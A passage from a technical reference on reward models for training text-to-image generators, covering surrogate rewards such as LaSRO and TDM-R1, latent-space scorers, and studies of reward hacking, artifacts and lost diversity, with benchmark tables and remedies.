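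Bai and colleagues reward a score for a preferred image only if it exceeds the rejected image's average score by a small margin, and a score for a rejected image only if it falls below the preferred image's average by that margin. To avoid pushing scores to the extremes, they give no extra reward for a wider gap.

They report 71.2% accuracy on GenAI-Bench and 67.9% on the text-to-image part of MMRB2, compared with 70.8% and 60.2% for HPSv3. These figures exclude the pairs that their scorer rated as ties, which made up 12.2% of the first test and 20.7% of the second. Counting each tie as half right lowers their accuracy to 68.4% and 63.9%. HPSv3's continuous scores hardly ever tie, so HPSv3 is probably better on GenAI-Bench. Using expected scores, as Z-Reward does, might resolve some of the ties.

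The scorer was still a useful training signal. Flow-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.73 and its DPG-Bench score from 83.8 to 85.3.

Reasoning also slows this kind of training less than you might expect from the token counts. Bai and colleagues run the scorer on a separate server, which scores one batch of images while the generator makes the next. If generating a batch and scoring it each take 10 seconds, ten batches take 110 seconds instead of 200.

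Wang and colleagues, whose RationalRewards scorer also writes out its reasoning, argue that reasoning makes reward hacking harder. When they trained Qwen-Image on scorers that output only a number, the reward kept rising while the images got visibly worse. The images did not get worse when they used their own scorer. They suggest that a scorer can't easily give an undeserved high score if it has to justify the score first. Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on that explanation, since a model can write a plausible justification that has little effect on its score. The scorers also differed in their training data and backbones, so something other than reasoning may have protected the images. Z-Reward's teacher and student would make a cleaner test, because they give similar scores and only the teacher reasons. Training the same generator on each with a policy-gradient method would show whether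 the reasoning protects against reward hacking.

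## LaSRO: giving a gradient to a reward that has none

Z-Reward's student can learn from the teacher's probabilities, which vary smoothly, but some rewards consist of only a final number, computed by a process that no gradient can pass through. For example, a program might ask a VLM a list of yes-or-no questions about an image and return the share of "yes" answers. Or one model might caption the image and another measure how closely the caption matches the prompt.

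*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaSRO for rewards that have no gradient. LaSRO trains a network to imitate the reward, which can be any program that returns a score, and then trains the generator on that network's gradient. The team, at Zoom Communications, developed the method for generators that make an image in one or two steps, where policy-gradient training worked badly.

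### Why policy gradients struggle with two steps

Two-step generators come from step distillation, which trains a network to do in one or two steps what a diffusion model does in dozens. LaSRO's main test case is a latent consistency model (LCM) that makes images 1,024 pixels wide. It predicts the finished latent from pure noise x_T, adds fresh noise z to the prediction, and predicts once more:

x₁ = α·f(x_T) + σ·z

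x₀ = f(x₁)

Policy-gradient training needs a probability for each step. The first line provides one because x₁ follows a Gaussian centred on α·f(x_T). In the second line, the generator always produces the same x₀ from a given x₁, so there is no probability density to differentiate, and the method can't directly adjust the step that produces the final image.

There is also little randomness to learn from. A 40-step sampler can add fresh noise at nearly every step, but this one adds it only once. Jia and colleagues show that images from the same prompt and starting noise become much more alike as the number of steps falls. Different starting noise would make the images more varied, but the generator's weights don't affect that noise, so a high reward from lucky starting noise gives little information about how to change the weights.

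Finally, each step has to cover a wide range of noise levels, so two nearly identical values of x₁ can lead to quite different images and rewards. This makes estimates of the policy gradient noisy.

A method designed to handle these problems may do better than standard methods. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) adapts reinforcement learning to few-step generators, partly by estimating each step's contribution separately, and reports consistently better rewards across several few-step settings.

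### The training loop

LaSRO first trains the surrogate on images from the original generator:

1. Generate several images for each prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. Score the images with the black-box reward and rank them.
3. Train the surrogate to reproduce the ranking from the images' latents, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

It then alternates between two updates:

1. Generate images and change the generator's weights along the surrogate's gradient.
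2. Score new images from the changed generator with the black-box reward, and retrain the surrogate on them.

The surrogate's backbone is the U-Net (the denoising network) of a pretrained diffusion model. It takes latents as input, so its gradient reaches the generator without passing through the decoder. The generator's loss rewards the predictions from both the first and final steps, and includes the original distillation loss to keep the generator from drifting. To stabilise training, the program also tracks the moving average and maximum of the surrogate's score.

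Jia and colleagues compare LaSRO to actor-critic methods, with the surrogate as the critic. Policy-gradient training has to learn from the generator's own random choices, but a critic can learn from any scored image, so LaSRO can vary the starting noise freely. However, the inequality that D'Oro and Jaśkowski proved for critics also applies here, and LaSRO's loss measures only whether the surrogate orders images correctly, not whether its gradient is correct.

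### How yes-or-no answers acquire a slope

It may seem odd that a smooth score can come out of answers that are only ever "yes" or "no". The Bradley–Terry loss explains how. Suppose the reward is a single answer. Among images that the surrogate can't distinguish from image a, a share p_a get a "yes", and p_b is the same share for image b. If tied pairs are left out, the odds that a ranks above b are

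p_a(1 − p_b) / [p_b(1 − p_a)]

The loss is lowest when the margin equals the logarithm of these odds:

r(a) − r(b) = ln[p_a / (1 − p_a)] − ln[p_b / (1 − p_b)]

The ideal score is the log-odds of a "yes", plus a constant. With p_a = 0.6 and p_b = 0.3, the margin is 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25. If the prompt asks for a teddy bear wearing boxing gloves, the log-odds can rise gradually as the gloves become clearer, even though the answer flips only once. This works only if the surrogate generalises, because a network that memorised every answer would reproduce the jumps.

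### Why the surrogate needs retraining

A surrogate is only reliable near the images it has learned from, and training is meant to move the generator away from them. For example, suppose an image is a single number x with true reward −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. If the original generator makes images between 0 and 0.5, the best straight-line surrogate has a slope of 1.5. A generator that follows it will improve until x = 1, then continue past the peak. At x = 2 the true reward is −1, worse than the −0.56 at the middle of the original range, but the surrogate's score is still rising.

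If the program retrains the surrogate when the images are around 1.5, the fitted slope becomes −1 and the generator moves back. A real surrogate is much more flexible than a straight line, but its training data contain just as little information about images that the generator hasn't made yet.

Retraining the surrogate corrects its errors in imitating the reward, but not errors in the reward itself. It also requires querying the reward throughout training, which is easy when a program computes the reward but expensive when annotators provide it.

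### What LaSRO achieved

The first test used ImageReward as the reward, and LaSRO treated it as a black box. The table shows the average ImageReward score on prompts from MJHQ-30K, which was not used for training in this test.

| Method | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original LCM | 0.609 | 0.781 |
| PSO | – | 0.821 |
| DDPO, adapted to LCMs | – | 0.830 |
| GORS, adapted to LCMs | – | 0.836 |
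| LaSRO | 0.946 | 0.998 |

PSO learns from pairs of better and worse images, and GORS repeatedly generates images, keeps the good ones and trains on them. LaSRO's two-step gain of 0.217 is about four times that of the best competing method. The trained generator scores higher in one step than the original does in two. LaSRO also works on SDXL-Turbo, which is distilled differently from LCMs, raising its two-step score from 0.839 to 0.957.

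However, ImageReward was both the training target and the evaluation metric, so the result shows that LaSRO is good at raising a given reward, but not that people would prefer the images. Jia and colleagues tried to limit reward hacking by looking at images while they tuned each method. They also reported the checkpoint with the best FID, measured against MJHQ-30K's reference images, which should rule out checkpoints whose images had drifted far from the reference set. But FID is a weak substitute for human ratings, because it ranked generators almost in reverse order of human preference in Kirstain and colleagues' test.

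The second reward measured attribute binding, or whether each object has the right properties, as in "blue flowers and red leaves". For every noun phrase in the prompt, BLIP answered whether the object was there and whether it had the right attribute. Each "yes" counted as 1 and each "no" as 0. The original version of the test used BLIP's raw output for "yes", so a method like Diffusion-DRF could have followed BLIP's gradient directly. Jia and colleagues rounded that output to make the score easier to interpret, which removed the gradient.

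The third reward would have been harder to make differentiable. The captioning model Florence-2 described the image in words, and BERTScore compared the description with the prompt.

LaSRO beat both the original LCM and GORS on these two rewards. The other methods were unstable and did worse than GORS. The gain in caption match was small, since all the plotted scores lie roughly between 0.545 and 0.56.

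Jia and colleagues also changed one part of LaSRO at a time and trained on ImageReward again. All of these changes lowered the score:

- replacing the surrogate's diffusion backbone with CLIP or with BLIP
- leaving out the reward for the first step's prediction
- not retraining the surrogate during generator training
- using a training scheme common for ordinary diffusion models, which doesn't directly target images made in one or two steps
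- replacing the surrogate with ImageReward itself and following ImageReward's own gradient

### The surrogate's gradient against the original's

The last change is the most interesting, because an approximation normally works less well than the original. ImageReward is differentiable, so its exact gradient was available, but the generator reached a higher ImageReward score by following the gradient of a surrogate that approximates it. The curves are plotted on a scale from 0.80 to 1.00, so the surrogate's lead is at most about 0.2.

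Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to robustness. LaSRO still worked fairly well when they added noise to the reward. A network that learns from many noisy rankings can't reproduce the noise, so it learns the general trend.

The rippled scorer from the start of this reference, x + 0.01·sin(1000x), shows how losing detail can improve a gradient. Suppose a surrogate smooths it by averaging its values over a window of width w. The slope of that average is

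[r(x + w/2) − r(x − w/2)] / w

which is the cruder method that worked well there. The smoothed surrogate predicts the scorer's values slightly less accurately and is a much better guide for improving them.

ImageReward may well have ripples of this kind, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused the difference. Its gradient also has to pass from a 224-pixel copy of the image back through the decoder, while the surrogate's starts in the latent. A surrogate with a BLIP backbone, which ImageReward also uses, did worse than one with a diffusion backbone, which suggests that this matters. High-frequency noise in the images can be ruled out as a cause. Earlier work found that following a scorer's gradient during distillation produced such noise, but Jia and colleagues saw none when they trained the generator after distillation.

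The result is surprising because the test was scored with ImageReward, which favoured the exact gradient. If the generator had learned to exploit flaws in ImageReward, its score would have gone up. The result is less surprising if the settings for this variant were also chosen to avoid reward hacking by keeping the images good, since the exact gradient might otherwise have reached a higher score but produced worse images. In that case, the surrogate's advantage would be raising the score further before the images deteriorate, which is arguably more useful. People would have to compare the images to confirm this.

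### TDM-R1: a diffusion model as the surrogate

*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) uses the same overall loop for four-step generators. Its generator comes from Trajectory Distribution Matching (TDM), a distillation method that adds no fresh noise between steps. Each intermediate latent leads to exactly one image, so TDM-R1 can assign that image's reward to the latent. With random steps, the same latent could lead to many images, and any one image's reward would be a noisy estimate of their average reward.

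Instead of adding an output layer to a backbone, Luo and colleagues define the score through probabilities. They train a copy of the diffusion model, p_φ, and compare it with a reference model, p_ref:

score(x, c) ≈ β · average of ln[ p_φ(path to x) / p_ref(path to x) ] + β·ln Z(c)

Here the path is the sequence of noisier latents that leads to x, β sets the scale, and Z(c) depends only on the prompt. A latent gets a high score if p_φ makes it more likely than the reference does. Training the scorer therefore means training p_φ to make good images more likely.

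It learns from groups instead of pairs. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and the program normalises their rewards as in group-based policy-gradient training. If A_i is the normalised reward of image i, the loss is

−ln σ( Σ_i A_i · score_i )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the above-average images on one side, the rest on the other, and each image weighted by its distance from the mean. If one of four images passes a test and three fail, the passing image gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The weights always sum to zero, so Z(c) cancels and doesn't have to be computed.

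The generator is then trained to raise the score while staying close to the original diffusion model, and training alternates between the two networks. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. "Lettering" is how accurately the images reproduce requested text, and the second column gives the number of network runs per image.

| Generator | Runs | GenEval | Lettering | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
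|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on GenEval | 80 | 0.95 | – | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| TDM | 4 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 5.41 | 0.99 | 22.36 |
| TDM-R1, trained on GenEval | 4 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 5.42 | 1.11 | 22.39 |
| TDM-R1, trained on lettering | 4 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 5.45 | 1.09 | 22.62 |

TDM-R1 nearly matches Flow-GRPO's GenEval score with a twentieth of the network runs, and without Flow-GRPO's drop in aesthetics. Most of the gain came where the four-step generator was weakest, with its score for object positions rising from 0.23 to 0.93 and its counting score from 0.49 to 0.88. The reward didn't include the metrics in the last three columns, so they offer some evidence against reward hacking. But they are still automatic scores, and are weak evidence about long prompts. In Tang and colleagues' test, a FLUX.1-dev model trained on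 GenEval's checks handled long prompts badly.

Adding an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss to TDM's distillation loss worked much worse. The score improved a little at first, then the images became blurry and the score fell. Luo and colleagues explain that such losses amount to weighted denoising losses, which tend to produce blurry images with only a few steps.

TDM-R1 also tested retraining, by comparing a surrogate that kept learning with a frozen one taken from a diffusion model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The reward rose more slowly and ended lower with the frozen surrogate, which couldn't adapt to the generator's current weaknesses and had learned from a different model's images. The two surrogates also had different training histories, so this comparison isolates the effect of retraining less well than LaSRO's, but both favor retraining.

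Since the surrogate is a diffusion model, it can also generate images. With 80 network runs, it scored 0.89 on GenEval, below the 0.92 of the four-step generator trained with it. As RewardDance's experiments also suggested, a network's own performance doesn't reliably predict how well it will train another network.

Luo and colleagues also trained a four-step version of Z-Image, which has 6 billion parameters, on HPSv3 without using HPSv3's gradient. Their version scored 9.90 on HPSv3, compared with 9.13 for the four-step Z-Image-Turbo and 7.32 for the original with 100 runs. It also scored higher on GenEval, with 0.77 compared with 0.73 for Turbo and 0.66 for the original. They don't give scores for their four-step version before reinforcement learning, so part of the lead may come from distillation.

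### DiT-Reward: scoring with the generator's own features

LaSRO's diffusion backbone is part of a wider trend towards scorers that read latents. Zhang, Da and colleagues (*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, 2025) reuse parts of a diffusion model to predict preferences at any noise level, which is difficult for scorers that need pixels. They report training 2.5 to 28 times faster than with existing preference methods. *DRM* (2026) also scores noisy latents, and reports that rewarding each denoising step made reinforcement learning converge in 2.5 times fewer training steps.

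Those results leave open whether a generator's features predict people's preferences as well as a VLM's do. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by turning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters, into a scorer and training it on the same mix of data as HPSv3.

The network expects noisy latents, so DiT-Reward first adds a tiny amount of noise ε to the finished latent z:

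z′ = 0.995·z + 0.005·ε

The scorer runs the generator's network once on z′ and the prompt, averages the image features in each of four layers, and passes the averages to a small output network that gives the score. Its training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives preference accuracy in percent.

| Scorer | HPDv3 | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
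| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| DiT-Reward, backbone frozen | 72.3 | 78.0 | 60.9 | 57.5 |
| DiT-Reward, 2.5-billion-parameter backbone | 71.5 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 57.9 |

DiT-Reward is slightly ahead on all four tests, but the Pick-a-Pic comparison is doubtful. Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3 on that test, while the 65.1% comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran the released model under PickScore's protocol. The lead on the other three tests is less than a point, so it is safer to conclude that the two backbones are about equally good.

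The frozen version is more revealing, because only its output network learned from preferences. On the ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic pairs it is no better than plain CLIP, which gets 57.1% and 60.8%. On HPDv3 it reaches 72.3%, compared with 63.5% for a CLIP model trained on the same data. As with HPSv3++, some of that accuracy may come from recognising which generator made an image, and that wouldn't help a scorer compare images from a single generator.

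A scorer that uses the generator's latent space is also fast. DiT-Reward takes 54 milliseconds to score a 512-pixel image from its latent and 154 milliseconds from pixels, while HPSv3 takes 89. The speed advantage disappears if the generator uses a different latent space.

Yang and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, once on each scorer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the images for 2,048 prompts at 18 points during training. The table shows average overall ratings out of 10.

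| Training signal | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

DiT-Reward led at all 18 points, with better realism, detail and visual quality. Averaged over the run, GPT-5 rated images from the model trained on HPSv3 slightly below those from the same model without that training. But HPSv3 kept a small advantage of about 0.1 points in following the prompt, perhaps because a VLM backbone processes text better.

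Sharing a backbone with the generator didn't prevent reward hacking. Visible artifacts appeared around step 1,020 with both scorers, and DiT-Reward's score kept rising after the outside ratings peaked. Like LaSRO's gradient, DiT-Reward's could reach the generator without passing through a decoder, but Yang and colleagues didn't use it to train a generator.

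## Artifacts under reinforcement learning: how scorer errors reach the images

Artifacts appeared in the runs that compared DiT-Reward with HPSv3, even though those runs used only the values of the scores. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator on several scorers in turn, tracked it with eight automatic measures, and found malformed objects under every scorer.

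### One generator, four rewards

The generator was Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It builds an image by sampling discrete tokens one at a time, unlike a diffusion model, so no exact reward gradient can pass through the sampling.

HPS v2 was the preference scorer. Two other scorers measured consistency with the prompt: Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the requested objects, and ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS v2 with Grounding DINO. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but Hong and colleagues plot the HPS v2 run only to step 1,200, because its measurements collapsed soon afterwards.

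Each generator improved mainly on measures that resemble its own reward. Training on HPS v2 raised the HPS v2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for composition and consistency with the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the opposite. Scores from PickScore and from UnifiedReward, a VLM scorer meant to cover both quality and consistency, did not rise steadily under any reward.

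The HPS v2 run produced vivid, over-saturated pictures, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle. But all four runs produced bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and blends such as a human body with a bear's head.

To see why the scores didn't discourage these flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair has two images for the same prompt, one that human annotators judged clean and one they judged flawed. In the table, accuracy counts a tie as half right.

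| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS v2 does no better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor seems to favour the flawed image. When Grounding DINO and ORM give the two images different scores, they usually score the clean one higher, but they tie on more than 70% of pairs, and in a tie the generator gets no more reward for the clean image than for the flawed one.

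This explains why training didn't remove the artifacts, but it is weaker evidence that training caused them. All four rewards raised GPT-4o's realism ratings for the 1-billion-parameter model on the WISE benchmark. The clearest case of hacking is the larger model trained on HPS v2. Its aesthetics rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653, while realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency with the prompt fell from 0.434 to 0.416. No people rated the trained generators' images.

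### Does hacking need a gradient?

According to Hong and colleagues, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) hypothesizes that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward gradient. The Janus-Pro results show that a generator can exploit a scorer without that access. But the study has no gradient-based run for comparison, so it can't show whether access makes hacking more likely. A fair test would train the same generator with and without the reward gradient, stop both runs at the same score, and have people compare the images.

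There is a reason to expect some difference. Policy-gradient training climbs the average score over the images that the generator currently makes, and averaging smooths the scorer. Take the rippled scorer from the start of this reference, x + 0.01·sin(1000x), and let the generator make images x from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. The average score is

μ + 0.01·e^(−(1000s)²/2)·sin(1000μ)

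With s = 0.01, the exponential factor is e^(−50), so the ripple practically vanishes and the slope with respect to μ is 1. The gradient from direct backpropagation still includes the full ripple.

Averaging does not remove a broad bias. If the scorer adds half a point for every unit of saturation, the average score rises at the same rate. Training on score values alone should therefore protect against fine patterns that only a gradient can find, but not against a bias toward bright colours. This training can reinforce only what the generator sometimes produces by chance, but generators produce extra limbs and strong colours quite often, so it can reinforce both.

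### Why combining scorers helps only in part

Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS v2 and Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains than using either alone, but the images still looked saturated and had artifacts. Adding the two scores blocks changes that raise one but lower the other by more, though it does not address flaws that neither scorer penalises. On the 143 pairs where Grounding DINO scores both images equally, the sum ranks them exactly as HPS v2 does, which is close to random.

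*Pref-GRPO* reports a similar result for FLUX.1-dev. On its own benchmark of 600 prompts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro grades, training on HPS v2 lowered the model's score from 61.3 to 58.8. Adding the CLIP score to the reward raised the benchmark score to 61.8, but some over-saturation remained. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, which were not used in training, all rose in the HPS v2 run, so checking the images with them would have suggested an improvement.

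Training on several preference scorers can produce worse images than training on one. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward together. The resulting model's images beat the original generator's in only 38.2% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 52.2% after training on PickScore alone. They attribute the worse result to a bias towards looks that all four scorers share.

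Pairing PickScore with a different kind of scorer, a checklist, helped. The checklist is a set of yes-or-no questions that a language model derives from each prompt and a VLM answers. If a requested dog is missing, for example, questions about its colour automatically count as "no". People compared the resulting generator with six others in 1,899 votes, and it won 64.1% of them. It won 70.2% against the four-scorer combination, but only 55.9% against the original generator.

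Another approach is to penalise disagreement. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, average several scorers and subtract a multiple of their variance:

reward = mean − λ · variance

The penalty is zero when the scorers agree, even if they agree on a mistake. Kim and colleagues' method also has a second part, which doesn't depend on disagreement. It compares each image's score with the scores the same image gets under slightly different prompts, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". They report that their method got twice as many wins as the ordinary scorers when people judged how well images fit the prompt.

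### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to detect only artifacts, which the other scorers tend to miss. It is an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B prompted with a carefully tuned question, and they used about 200 labelled images to build it.

The first version of the question asked only whether the image had unrealistic artifacts. The tuning program collects images that the current question misjudges, has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the rewrites that best predict the human labels. After several rounds, the question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability the VLM assigns to the answer "no".

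ArtifactReward gives the clean image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80%. Hong and colleagues don't mention a separate test set, so its accuracy on new images may be lower.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the existing rewards and trained again. The table shows GPT-4o's realism ratings on WISE.

| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
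|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS v2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in every case, and by more than it had with a second conventional scorer. Consistency with the prompt changed much less. The aesthetic rating of the HPS v2 runs fell from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small model and from 0.653 to 0.582 for the large one. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colours. ArtifactReward is itself a frozen VLM that a generator could learn to exploit, and the only checks for this relied on model judges.

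### When four equal images get unequal rewards

Scorer errors can also reach the images through the normalisation step in group-based training, which *Pref-GRPO* blames for reward hacking. Suppose that four images of the same prompt get HPS v2 scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283. The mean is 0.2815 and the standard deviation is 0.00112, so the normalised scores, or advantages, are

−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34

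Scores of 0.25, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.31 would give exactly the same advantages as four scores spaced 0.001 apart. With HPS v2's temperature of about 100, a gap of 0.001 corresponds to only a 52.5% predicted chance that people would choose the higher-scoring image. If the four images are equally good and the gaps are scoring noise, the generator gets a full-strength training signal that contains no information.

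Pure noise mostly averages out over many prompts, so it slows training more than it misdirects it, but a small, consistent bias does not. If the scorer gives saturated images an extra 0.001, this hardly matters in a group whose scores differ by 0.02 because of real differences in quality, but it decides the whole ranking in a group of otherwise equal images. Such groups probably become more common as training makes the images more alike.

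*Pref-GRPO* has a VLM compare every pair of images in the group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. With FLUX.1-dev, this raised the score on the paper's benchmark to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores. Training on UnifiedReward's scores also made the images drift towards darkness, which did not happen with win rates. For groups of eight images, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3.

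The paper's explanation is that win rates spread out more than scores, but the program normalises the win rates too. In the example, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as with scores. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. If the fourth score were 0.300, its advantage would be 1.73 with scores and 1.34 with win rates. But win rates would also push the advantages of the other three images further apart than scores would, even though those images have nearly equal scores.

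A control experiment separated the two changes by only converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. This raised the benchmark score only from 63.6 to 64.3, so most of the gain came from the VLM that compares pairs. But judging by sample images, the conversion considerably reduced the dark drift, so it seems to help for some reason other than a larger spread.

Changing the divisor is a more direct fix. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole 48-prompt batch. If that standard deviation were 0.01, the four advantages in the example would shrink to between −0.15 and 0.15.

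### Five million votes and a veto

In an October 2026 paper, Ban, Hsu and colleagues at Arena combine most of the remedies above. Arena is a site where users vote on images from competing generators. The preference scorer is Qwen3.6-27B with a new output layer, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 5 million votes covering images from more than 100 generators.

During the scorer's training, the team randomly changed every image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifted the hue slightly and added faint noise. The vote stayed the same, so the scorer could learn little from small differences in these properties. The team didn't train a scorer without these perturbations, so their contribution is unknown. The perturbations also can't stop a scorer from rewarding a much larger rise in saturation.

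The other parts are easier to assess. One checklist asks whether the image contains what the prompt requests. A second penalises unrequested additions, but only for prompts that a language model classed as strict, such as a logo with "no background". The team then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring exploits: garbled text, and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. For each exploit they wrote a question for a VLM to answer during training. A detected exploit cancels any positive preference reward:

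new reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if the VLM detects an exploit and 0 otherwise. Images without a detected exploit receive no bonus.

The table shows the trained FLUX.2-dev's win rate (%) against the original on 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Each column uses a different preference scorer.

| Reward | Arena scorer | PickScore |
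|---|---|---|
| Preference scorer alone | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| With content checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| With penalty for additions on all prompts | 60.5 | 52.0 |
| With penalty for additions on strict prompts | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| With veto on exploits as well | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Last two generators merged | 66.0 | 62.6 |

The scorer trained on five million votes was not safe to use as the only training signal. With either preference scorer, the generator increasingly left out requested content as training continued. The content checklist made the largest difference. The full recipe with PickScore, an old CLIP model, did much better than the Arena scorer alone.

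Even with the checklists, training the scorer on more votes raised the generator's win rate. The generator won 53.7% of comparisons with a scorer trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all the votes.

Training with the veto alone brought no overall gain, although the resulting generator won more often on content and clean lettering. The benefit came from averaging the LoRA corrections of the generators trained with and without the veto. Using the detectors' answers as an ordinary reward was clearly worse than the veto, with 52.6% for the Arena scorer and 41.9% for PickScore.

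These percentages overstate the performance of all the trained generators, because the team picked the best of five checkpoints using the same prompts. On 791 public prompts, the content checklist scored 55.6%, including the penalty for additions raised that by less than a percentage point, and the merged generator reached 60.1%.

Arena's users also preferred the trained generators in blind votes. The original FLUX.2-dev had an Elo rating of 1,133, the generator trained without the veto reached 1,190, and the merged one reached 1,202. The merged generator's 69-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Its 12-point lead over the generator trained without the veto is within the margin of error, so the votes don't confirm that the veto and the merging helped.

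### Lost diversity

Raters who see one image per prompt can't notice that a generator has started making the same picture every time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, measured this loss of variety after group-based policy-gradient training. The table shows the average difference between images as estimated by DreamSim, a network that predicts how different two images look to people. DRIFT is the team's method, and "penalty" refers to the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

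| Generator and scorer | Original | Trained | Trained with penalty | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.570 |
| SD 1.5, HPS v2 | 0.748 | 0.425 | 0.434 | 0.574 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.469 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPS v2 | 0.647 | 0.387 | 0.403 | 0.446 |

Ordinary training removed about 40% to 50% of the images' variety, and the penalty prevented little of this loss. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains, fell from 79 to 37 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore.

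Scorer errors aren't needed for this. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible generator makes each image x with probability

p(x) ∝ p_original(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

If the original generator makes two images equally often and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring image becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.01. This collapse onto the higher-scoring image would happen even with a perfect scorer, because the objective favors the best image for each prompt and includes no reward for variety.

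DRIFT adds a bonus for differences within a group, adds noise to the prompt's representation during training, and learns only from the half of the images that lie closest together. The last step fits poorly with *Pref-GRPO*'s diagnosis because it tends to narrow the spread of scores within a group. Yet it gave higher rewards and more variety than choosing images with widely spread scores. But Liu and colleagues measured quality with the scorer they trained on, so the higher rewards could be partly due to hacking.

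### The missing curve

A direct way to study reward hacking is to plot the scorer's number and an independent judgment at many points during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did this for language models, with a "gold" reward model in place of people. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score when choosing the best of n answers follows

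gold score = d · (α − β·d)

It rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the trained scorer's score keeps rising. Both α and β change smoothly with the scorer's size, so a developer can predict where the peak will be.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) instead varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, from 600 to 300,000. The height of the gold peak grew with √(log M). If that trend continued, achieving the same gain again would take about 4,000 times as much data.

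No study found so far plots a surrogate scorer against human judgment as an image generator trains, though several come close. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) uses ImageReward to check generators trained on other scorers, but ImageReward may share those scorers' errors. Ban and colleagues use Gemini to judge successive checkpoints, and the DiT-Reward team uses two VLMs. *Arena-T2I Hard* uses human votes, but only to compare finished generators.

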